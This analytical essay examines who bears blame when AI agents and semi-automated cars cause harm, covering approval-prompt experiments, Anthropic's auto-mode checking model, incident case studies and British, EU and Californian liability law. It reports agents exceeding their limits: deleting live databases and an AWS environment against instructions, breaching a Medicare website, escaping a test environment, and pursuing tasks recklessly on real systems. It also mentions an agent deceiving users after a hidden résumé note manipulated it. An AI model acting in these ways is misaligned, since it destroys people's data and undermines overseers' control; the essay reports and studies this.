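| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
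| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a log to a plain statement of the consequence, may also have helped, but with 20 people per group the difference could be due to chance. Real users would probably do worse than these figures, because they don't expect half of the requests to be harmful.

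People who don't work in software face similar requests when an agent handles their email or travel. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these overreaching actions 40% of the time. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, 88% of the group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. But 35% let it read the private messages.

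Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It isn't clear why they were more permissive, and Yan did not assign all of them at random. All the groups reported feeling highly in control, including the one that allowed the most unrequested actions.

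Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of 36 programmers. Their coding agent sometimes produced code that passed the visible checks but broke one of the requirements. The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

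The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. They may have improved because they were getting used to the task, but the feedback probably helped too. Someone who approves prompts all day rarely gets such feedback, because most careless approvals are harmless.

An agent is even harder to supervise when an attacker has compromised it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents, including one manipulated by a note hidden in a résumé to influence a hiring decision. Fewer than one in ten participants noticed that the agent was deceiving them.

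### One harmful prompt every ten days

Suppose a programmer sees 200 approval prompts a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. Both numbers are invented to illustrate what different approval habits would lead to. At those rates, she would meet a harmful prompt once every ten working days on average, or 25 times in a year of 250 working days.

| How she reviews | Chance of catching each harmful prompt | Caught in a year | Approved in a year |
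|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3% | 1 | 24 |
| Gets worse during the day, as Anthropic's testers did | 8% | 2 | 23 |
| Does as well as the average tester | 13.6% | 3 | 22 |
| Does as well as people given a short description | 45% | 11 | 14 |
| Does as well as people told the combined effect | 76% | 19 | 6 |

The 8% figure is based on the assumption that she answers all 200 prompts in one session and catches 17% of the harmful ones in the first 50 and 5% in the remaining 150.

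The first row describes someone who has stopped reading the approval prompts. Her approval rate is 97%, the average for Claude Code users. A careful programmer who refuses every harmful command, and some she merely dislikes, has the same rate. An employer or a court that knew only the approval rate couldn't tell them apart.

Careful review also takes a lot of time. People who were told the combined effect spent a median of 33 seconds on each prompt. At that rate, 200 prompts would take her an hour and 50 minutes a day. She would spend more than 18 hours reading for each harmful prompt she met, and would still approve about a quarter of the harmful ones. Employers might pay for that time if the typical harm were a leak of customers' medical records, but few would if it were a deleted file that someone could restore.

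The chance of approving a harmful prompt also grows over time. A programmer who catches 76% of harmful prompts would see two on average over twenty working days, and would have a 38% chance of approving at least one. A single harmful approval is therefore weak evidence that she was careless. Even a supervisor who caught 95% of harmful prompts, far better than any group in these experiments, would approve one about every 200 working days.

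### The case for fewer, better-placed prompts

Makers of agents argue that fewer approval prompts would make users safer. Anthropic says constant prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some then turn off the prompts. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because fatigue was making its engineers more likely to bypass all the checks.

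Anthropic's alternative works in two stages. A fast filter screens each action that carries some risk and flags anything suspicious. A slower check then reviews the flagged actions to avoid constantly stopping the agent for no reason. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something harmful.

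In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. With testers this inattentive, requiring both their approval and the checking model's for every command would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The independent software developer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads.

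Auto mode did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the checking model missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as risky but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

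Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and because flagged sessions aren't typical.

Many users want something between approving everything and approving nothing. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced coding-agent users, 11 of whom preferred to check in at key milestones. Another two wanted the agent to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action and work out afterward what had happened. The researchers recommend making important actions easier to review without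 constantly interrupting the user.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily help them choose better. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight safe actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of those seven, slightly more than the group that decided on all 18 actions. The simulated day was short, so neither group had much time to get tired, and asking less often might help after hundreds of prompts. But the result suggests that a well-placed prompt also has to explain why the action deserves attention.

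Making some approvals harder to give may help. Htin argues that the law should recognize "friction roles", in which a person has to take an active step before the system proceeds. A judge might have to write down her reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score. In high-stakes work, Htin would treat a system as defectively designed if it lacks such friction and its operators become complacent. A coding agent could similarly require the user to type a database's name before the agent deletes it. Users would tolerate this for one or two prompts a day but not for 200.

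### How far the comparison with driving holds

| | Level 2 driver | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Rare | Rare |
| Effect of experience | Tends to look away more unless safeguards are strong | Tends to approve more automatically |
| Author of the instructions | The carmaker | The agent's maker |
| Time to respond | Often a few seconds | Unlimited at an approval prompt, and possibly none in other modes |
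| Undoing a mistake | Impossible after a crash | Often possible |
| Information | The road itself | Mostly what the software shows |
| Limits set beforehand | Which roads to use it on, and how fast | Which files, accounts and commands it can use |

The first three rows give the reasons to expect the same problem in both jobs. In each job, a person learns from hundreds of uneventful hours or prompts that checking rarely matters, but the company that supplied the system has already told her to check.

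The clearest difference is that the user has time to decide. Nobody has to approve a command within three seconds, and a user who doesn't understand one can look it up or ask a colleague. If she approves it without reading it, she can't blame slow reactions. But she only has this time if the agent asks before it acts. In auto mode or with permissions bypassed, it may delete a folder before she has finished reading the line that describes the command, which leaves her in much the same position as a driver whose car gives no warning.

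Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. Programmers keep old versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad edit. Anthropic's sample included actions from other companies' software as well as coding tools, and Claude itself classified only 0.8% of the actions as seemingly irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones. If the software could reliably recognize those, it could ask for approval only for them. But a user can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it, and the programmers in Dissanayake's study missed most of the hidden defects, usually while feeling confident in the code.

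The user has worse information than the driver. McGee needed only to look up, whereas the user in the invoice example couldn't learn what was in the file from the prompt, however long she studied it. She could open the file, but she is unlikely to when the prompt gives her no reason to suspect it. Someone who can't read code may not understand the command at all. The user can still refuse it, but she has no good basis for doing so. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to give supervisors pseudo-choices, and a prompt that its reader can't evaluate comes close to one. Because the maker decides what the prompt shows, it bears more responsibility for the user's ignorance than a carmaker does for a driver who doesn't look at the road.

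The last difference, which counts against the user, is that she can limit what the agent does before it starts. She can decide which folders it can open, whether it can send email and whether it can access a live database. She can also run it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where its mistakes do little damage. None of this requires sustained attention, so the evidence about fatigue does not excuse doing it badly. Someone who turns off every prompt and gives an agent the password to her company's customer records resembles the driver who picks up her phone. Tracing supports blaming her for what follows, provided she understood roughly what she was risking.

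A user who approves one bad command after 150 good ones is closer to the driver whose mind wanders. She had more time than the driver and a button that worked, so she may deserve some blame, but the maker could predict that she or someone like her would make this mistake. Anthropic can hardly call such approvals unforeseeable after 910 of 1,053 testers made the same mistake. To its credit, it published the result and changed the default. The new default also moves most routine approvals from the user to a model that Anthropic built, which makes it harder to hold the user responsible for reviewing them.

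## Who was blamed when AI agents and tools caused harm

Outside experiments, AI agents have deleted databases and taken down live systems, and the companies involved have had to explain whose fault it was.

### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent that it sells to other companies and pushes its own staff to use. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the story, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

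In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected only a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

In its defense, Amazon said that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026), the agent normally needed approval from two people before deploying changes, but it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions.

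These accounts don't establish how much control the engineer had. Amazon explained what Kiro does by default, but not whether it requested approval this time or what the engineer saw. If the engineer approved a command to delete the environment, they had a real chance to prevent the outage. But a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent work without intervention. The engineer may also have expected a second person to check the change.

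The phrase "user error" is also unclear about who the user was, because Amazon did not say who had set the permissions. If an administrator set them, the person who made the mistake was not the person running Kiro. Either way, Amazon employed both people, built the agent and chose the safeguards.

The agent chose to delete the environment, and the permissions only made that possible. Amazon is right that an engineer with too much access could also have deleted it by hand.

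Amazon's managers had also set a goal that 80% of staff would use Kiro each week, and they tracked who did. That makes it harder to blame an engineer for choosing to use the agent. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which is close to the argument that makers should be held responsible for misuse they could have expected.

Afterward, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This sensible change suggests that the problem lay in the safeguards as well as in the engineer's permissions.

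The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage. The Decoder says it involved a different Amazon tool, Q Developer, so the public evidence links Kiro to only one outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### An engineer who followed an agent's advice

A few weeks later, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes a dispute over an internal document about them. The *Financial Times* had seen two versions. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

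Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting an "engineering team user error" have a broader impact than it should have.

Calling the mistake unrelated to AI is odd, because the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. Still, the case against this engineer looks stronger than the case against the one who used Kiro, because this engineer had at least a chance to check the advice before acting on it. The error would have been easier to catch if the tool showed that its source was an old wiki page, but Amazon did not say whether it did.

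Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store and had written that safeguards for using generative AI were not fully established. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### Coding agents that deleted their customers' data

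In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. He was "vibe coding", or describing what he wanted and letting the agent write the software. After nine days the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. His company, SaaStr, says on its website that the agent was warned eleven times in capital letters and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze on changes. SaaStr's staff also had not realized that the app used a single database for both testing and live data, which they describe, with a question mark, as their own fault. Lemkin therefore lacked information and a way to stop the agent, but he could have kept valuable data out of an experiment.

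Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted the blame. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a true freeze.

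The Stack, a trade publication, was harder on Lemkin. It mocked him for believing the agent when it wrongly told him that the data was unrecoverable, since Replit's quick-start guide explained how to restore it. That is a fair criticism of what he did after the deletion, but it doesn't show who caused the deletion. The Stack also noted that Lemkin had not published his full instructions to the agent, so outsiders must rely mostly on his account of what he told it.

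The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. The agent tried to fix a problem with its login details by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database, and the backups seemed to disappear with it.

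The agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, so any blame for Crane has to rest on what he did earlier. People quickly pointed to his choices. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X thought user error could be just as much to blame as Cursor and Railway. "You are responsible for your system," wrote one reader of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

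Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and Railway conceded much of his case. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token (a digital key) on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access but had not made it obvious which to choose. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately.

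Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. It also recovered the data after about two days, during which PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup. Crane can fairly be blamed for having no recent backup elsewhere, but he had less reason to expect an agent working on a test environment to find and use a key to the live one. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

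In both cases the user asked the agent to explain what it had done and published the answer. Replit's agent generated the words "This was a catastrophic failure on my part", and Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken. Many news stories quoted these confessions. But a language model can produce a plausible confession even if it doesn't describe what went wrong, and an agent can't compensate anyone. Treating the text as an admission of guilt is a new form of what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer.

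### Lawyers and a writer who had time to check

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer representing a man suing the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT for legal research. It produced made-up court decisions, and he cited them in a filing. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered copies, and Schwartz got the text from ChatGPT too. Castel fined Schwartz, Peter LoDuca, the colleague who had signed the filing, and their firm a total of $5,000.

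Castel wrote that using AI for help is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. Schwartz said he had not realized that ChatGPT could make up cases. That excuse was more plausible in early 2023 than it would be now, and his firm's database had limited coverage of federal cases. But he had weeks to look for the decisions, and a strong reason to doubt them once his opponents could not find them. Much of Castel's criticism was about how the lawyers behaved after that warning.

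Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a database of court cases involving material invented by AI, had recorded several hundred by the end of 2025. In July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, disqualified three lawyers from one of these cases, although only one had used ChatGPT. The other two had put their names to filings without checking the citations. Manasco did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such mistakes.

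Like Uber after the Tempe crash, the firm could point to a rule that an employee had broken. But the Alabama lawyers could do their job properly without their employer's help. A lawyer who looks up each case she cites will usually discover if one doesn't exist, even if she is tired of checking.

Freelance writers can also be blamed for errors made by AI tools. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited several of the nonexistent books to famous living novelists. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to write it for King Features, a company that supplies material to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he usually checks what AI gives him but had not this time, and that it was entirely his fault. King Features stopped working with him.

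Buscaglia was right to accept blame, because he could have looked up the 15 titles in a few minutes. Others could have checked them too. The *Sun-Times* distributed the supplement under its own name without a newsroom review, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the list. The *Sun-Times* apologized and said it would change how it handles material from outside suppliers. Buscaglia lost the work, while the organizations that published his list unread mostly suffered embarrassment. That seems harsh on him, but he had far too much control over the list to be a moral crumple zone.

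### Incidents with no outside user

When an AI company runs an agent itself, it has no customer to blame. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. This happened during a test run involving research into public spending on medicines, according to Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026). The agent opened public and non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), though the government did not believe it had reached any personal information.

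The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for the breach and for how it reported it. OpenAI notified the government on September 10 by emailing a department's general address. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. He also said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

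OpenAI said that its "models took actions we did not intend". This acknowledges that the models were OpenAI's but presents them as the ones that acted. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, accepted that the breach was unintended and that nobody had asked the agent for it. He saw this as a reason to blame OpenAI more, because it showed that companies were building the technology without safeguards. Lemkin and Crane had also said that their agents did something nobody asked for, but for them it was an excuse. The difference is reasonable, because the company that built an agent can do far more than a customer about its tendency to exceed its instructions.

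The Australian government shared some of the blame with OpenAI. Albanese's inquiry would also examine why the country's security agencies had failed to notice the breach. Marles conceded that the data had not been behind "a particularly high fence", and the government closed the portal and moved the data. Emails and text messages showed delays within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties".

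OpenAI had already reported a similar incident. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, the company said in July that one of its agents had left a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

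In both Amazon's Kiro incident and Anthropic's, a human error gave an agent more access than it should have had, and the agent then did something drastic. Amazon blamed the misconfiguration and concluded that AI was not at fault, while Anthropic also looked for a fault in its models. Anthropic's approach is more useful for preventing future incidents, since people will keep making configuration errors. But Anthropic was still judging its own product, and a company that presents itself as careful about safety benefits from being seen as candid.

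### When the user gets the blame

The lawyers and Buscaglia took most of the blame for their mistakes, and mostly deserved it. They had put their names to the work, had time to check it, and needed only ordinary skill to do so. The institutions that judged them also had more power over them than over the makers of the tools. A judge can fine the lawyer who signs a filing, but OpenAI was not a party to the Avianca case.

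Who gives the public account of a failure also seems to matter. Lemkin and Crane were customers with large audiences who could take their business elsewhere, and both saw the product change within days. The AWS employees had to speak anonymously, while their employer published the official explanation. The engineer who used Kiro comes closest of anyone in these cases to being a moral crumple zone, but Amazon did not name the engineer, and none of the reports mentions a punishment.

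Replit and Railway may have accepted fault partly because they had little to lose, since their customers got their data back and nobody was injured. A carmaker facing a lawsuit over a death has a much stronger reason to insist that the driver was solely to blame, and a company that makes agents might say the same of a user if one of its products caused a death.

When no outside user was involved, the blame went to the company. This fits the finding by Awad and colleagues that people blame a machine less when a person is supervising it. The support is weak, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic both built and operated the agents and would probably have received much of the blame anyway.

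These incidents are not a representative sample of the harm AI agents and tools cause. They became public because a founder posted about them, employees talked to reporters, a court published its decision or a government was the victim. An office worker who approves a bad command and loses her job over it would probably never make the news, and she is the kind of person Elish worries about most. Companies may also fix some failures quietly without blaming anyone. Reporting rules could make the record more complete, at least for security breaches. Australia may require AI companies to report such breaches under laws starting in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

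## Laws that decide in advance who is responsible

A jury divided the fault for the Key Largo crash more than six years after it happened, and Tesla is still appealing. A legislature can decide part of who is responsible before anyone is hurt, and so can a manufacturer that promises to pay for its product's mistakes. In a lecture on liability, Bergmann (2026) suggested that the costs of an accident should fall on whoever controls, causes or benefits from the risk. With automation, those may be three different parties, and control matters most in deciding whether a supervisor deserves blame.

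### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorize a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it and nobody watches it "with a view to immediate intervention". Every authorized car must have an authorized self-driving entity, a company that is generally responsible for keeping the car up to that standard. This will usually be the manufacturer or software developer.

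While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". She can't be guilty of speeding, running a red light or any other offense that arises from the way the car drives. She still has to be licensed and sober, insure the car and make sure children wear seatbelts.

Suppose she is reading a book on the motorway when the car comes to roadworks it can't handle. The car issues a "transition demand", a signal that she must take over within a set time. The government has to write rules designed to ensure that she can perceive the signal and has enough time to respond, and that the car drives safely in the meantime. The car must also deal safely with the situation if she never responds. The table shows who would be responsible for the driving at each stage.

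| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The company |
| The car has asked her to take over, and she still has time | The company |
| Time has run out and she hasn't taken over | The user, unless the car fails to handle this as safely as the rules require |
| She has taken over | The user, except for trouble the car caused that a careful driver couldn't have avoided |
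| She tampered with the car to use the system where it isn't authorized | The user |

The exception after a takeover is the best protection here against a moral crumple zone. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report that led to the Act, gives the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street and a user who takes over but can't avoid a collision. Without the exception, she could be guilty of an offense that the car had made unavoidable, because she was driving at the moment of impact.

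The Law Commissions also refused to make users respond to anything except a transition demand. German law expects users to react to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects them to react to emergency vehicles. The Commissions thought this was too much to ask of someone who has been told she needn't pay attention and may be listening to loud music. They cited reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be enough for a takeover, but said the evidence isn't clear. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in published studies, though some drivers take longer.

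Under the criminal liability part of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user who claims immunity must prove that the system was driving and, in most cases, that her time to take over had not run out. This weakens her protection in practice, because she will need the car's data to prove it and, as the crashes in Key Largo and Katy showed, the maker often sees that data first.

If an authorized car drives in a way that would be criminal for a human, the Law Commissions wanted a regulator to be able to fine the company, order changes or withdraw the car's authorization. They reserved criminal penalties mainly for companies and managers that mislead the regulator about safety or withhold information. A victim's family may resent this, since a human who drove the same way could go to prison. But the regulator doesn't have to find one employee whose carelessness amounts to a crime, which was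 the difficulty prosecutors faced with Uber after the Tempe crash. Victims also don't have to prove fault to get compensation, because the car's insurer pays them directly.

### Why Level 2 drivers get no protection

None of this applies to the driver of a Level 2 car. Her job is to watch the road and intervene immediately when necessary, so by definition the car isn't driving itself. The Act would have treated Vasquez, Riad and McGee as ordinary drivers.

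The Law Commissions justified the user-in-charge's immunity partly by the "problem of passivity", the finding that people are worse at watching a task than at doing it. They wrote that once a person's eyes and mind have wandered, she should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems. This reasoning applies better to the Level 2 driver, who has to watch passively and remains fully responsible, than to the user-in-charge, who doesn't have to watch anything.

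There is a good reason to draw the line there anyway. A Level 2 car isn't safe without someone watching it, and a driver who knew she was immune might stop watching. Many respondents to the Commissions' consultation also wanted a clear line between systems that need attention and systems that don't, so that nobody confuses the two. But this is a reason to give the driver a duty to watch, not to place all the blame on her when her mind wanders. A court could take the limits of attention into account without giving her immunity.

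Britain does protect Level 2 drivers in one way, by restricting how companies market the cars. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) lists eight terms, including "self-driving", "autonomous" and "driverless", that companies may not use from January 7, 2027 to market a car that isn't officially recognized as able to drive itself. That seems to rule out the name "Full Self-Driving" for a system that a driver must supervise. "Autopilot" isn't on the list, but a separate offense covers any marketing likely to make people think such a car can safely drive itself.

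Most of the Act is not yet in operation. The government can't authorize any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, which Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament it would receive in 2027. CMS (2026), in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until then, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so the immunity doesn't apply to anyone.

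The rules on permits for automated taxis and buses came into force in May 2026. Wayve and Uber have since launched a taxi service in London, but it is supervised, according to Wilson (2026) in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*. A person who sits in such a taxi ready to intervene is in much the same legal position as Vasquez was, and full implementation of the Act won't change that.

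### Makers that promise to pay

In March 2022 Mercedes-Benz announced that it would accept legal responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was driving. The magazine *Road & Track* told readers that such a crash would be "Mercedes' problem, not yours".

According to Vehicle Dynamics International's *Comment* (2022), Mercedes's promise covered crashes directly caused by a fault in the technology, but not those where the driver had "failed to comply with their duty of care". *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars* adds that the car gives a 10-second warning before it hands back control, and that Mercedes would not be liable if the driver failed to take over in time. Whether a "fault" caused a crash can also be disputed, since a crash can happen even when the system works exactly as designed, as Elish's account of autopilots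 shows.

Mercedes-Benz later wrote in its *Legal framework*, last updated in May 2024, that liability "depends on the individual case". The driver and the car's registered keeper are liable if the driver was careless, and the manufacturer may be liable if the product was defective. The company adds that the same is true of conventional cars. This supports the lawyers Nelson and Niehaus (2022), who called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers.

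American customers could use the system only up to 40 mph on certain highways in California and Nevada, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles also excluded construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. These limits made the promise easier to keep. After detecting a problem, the car has to drive itself safely during a 10-second warning, in which it covers about 590 feet at 40 mph. At 81 mph, the top speed Mercedes is aiming for in a future version, the distance would be about 1,190 feet.

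WardsAuto reports that the 2026 Mercedes S-Class will have a more capable Level 2 system instead of a Level 3 one. The new system works on city streets but needs a supervisor. BMW has dropped its Level 3 system too. S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3, partly because Level 3 brings "heavier legal exposure".

This is a serious problem for any law that holds the maker responsible only once the driver is allowed to look away. A company can avoid that responsibility by telling the driver to keep watching, even if its car is so good that she rarely needs to. The retreat also has commercial reasons. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward 'Eyes-Off' Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* (2026) reports that Mercedes blamed weak demand, and that a Level 3 highway system can cost up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much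 as a Level 2 system that also handles city streets.

Carmakers can take on some of the cost of crashes at Level 2 as well. On May 28, 2026, the Chinese carmaker BYD (2026) promised to pay for crashes in China that are legally the user's fault if they happen while its city driving system is on and the user is following the rules. The promise lasts a year. A day later a driver in Shenzhen scraped the car ahead, and BYD agreed to pay within 24 hours, according to Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026).

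BYD's pledge covers payment for a crash, but Chinese rules still make the driver legally responsible for driving safely, so she could presumably face charges over a death. BYD also inspects the car itself and decides whether the system or the driver was at fault. It has an incentive to be generous about minor damage the day after a product launch. A fatal crash involving an inattentive driver would be a better test of the pledge, because BYD could say that she wasn't using the system correctly.

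### Required overseers in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It divides the work of making that oversight possible between two companies.

Under Article 14, the company that develops the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

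These duties match the elements of control fairly well, since they cover information, skill and the means to act. They cover time less explicitly. An employer could appoint a trained person with full authority to reject an AI's recommendations but give her 400 a day to review, leaving her little time for each.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Knowing about this tendency may not help much, since many drivers in the Volvo experiments crashed despite being warned about the car's limits.

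Critics question whether laws should rely on human oversight. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. He would require agencies to provide evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what that person is supposed to do. The role might be to correct errors, slow the process down, or give people someone to hold accountable, and a person chosen for one of these jobs may be unable to do another.

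Htin describes how this can affect social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is harmed, or for following the software if it discriminates.

The AI Act imposes its duties and fines on organizations, so it doesn't make the overseer personally liable. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. An employer could use a complete file of training certificates and approval records to argue that only the overseer failed to do her job. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that logs and reviews may demonstrate control that exists only on paper.

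The duties that Article 26 of the EU AI Act places on employers could also protect the person overseeing the system. If her employer gave her no training, or punished people who overruled the system, it broke Article 26, and she can point to that breach if she is blamed. Whether the Act creates moral crumple zones may therefore depend on whether regulators check how oversight works in practice or only whether someone has the title of overseer.

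An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start applying that August. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, which have separate EU rules, and an ordinary coding agent is not high-risk just because it writes software.

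### Taking away the excuse that the AI did it

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, more directly prevents defendants from blaming the computer. If someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused them, defendants who developed, modified or used the system can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

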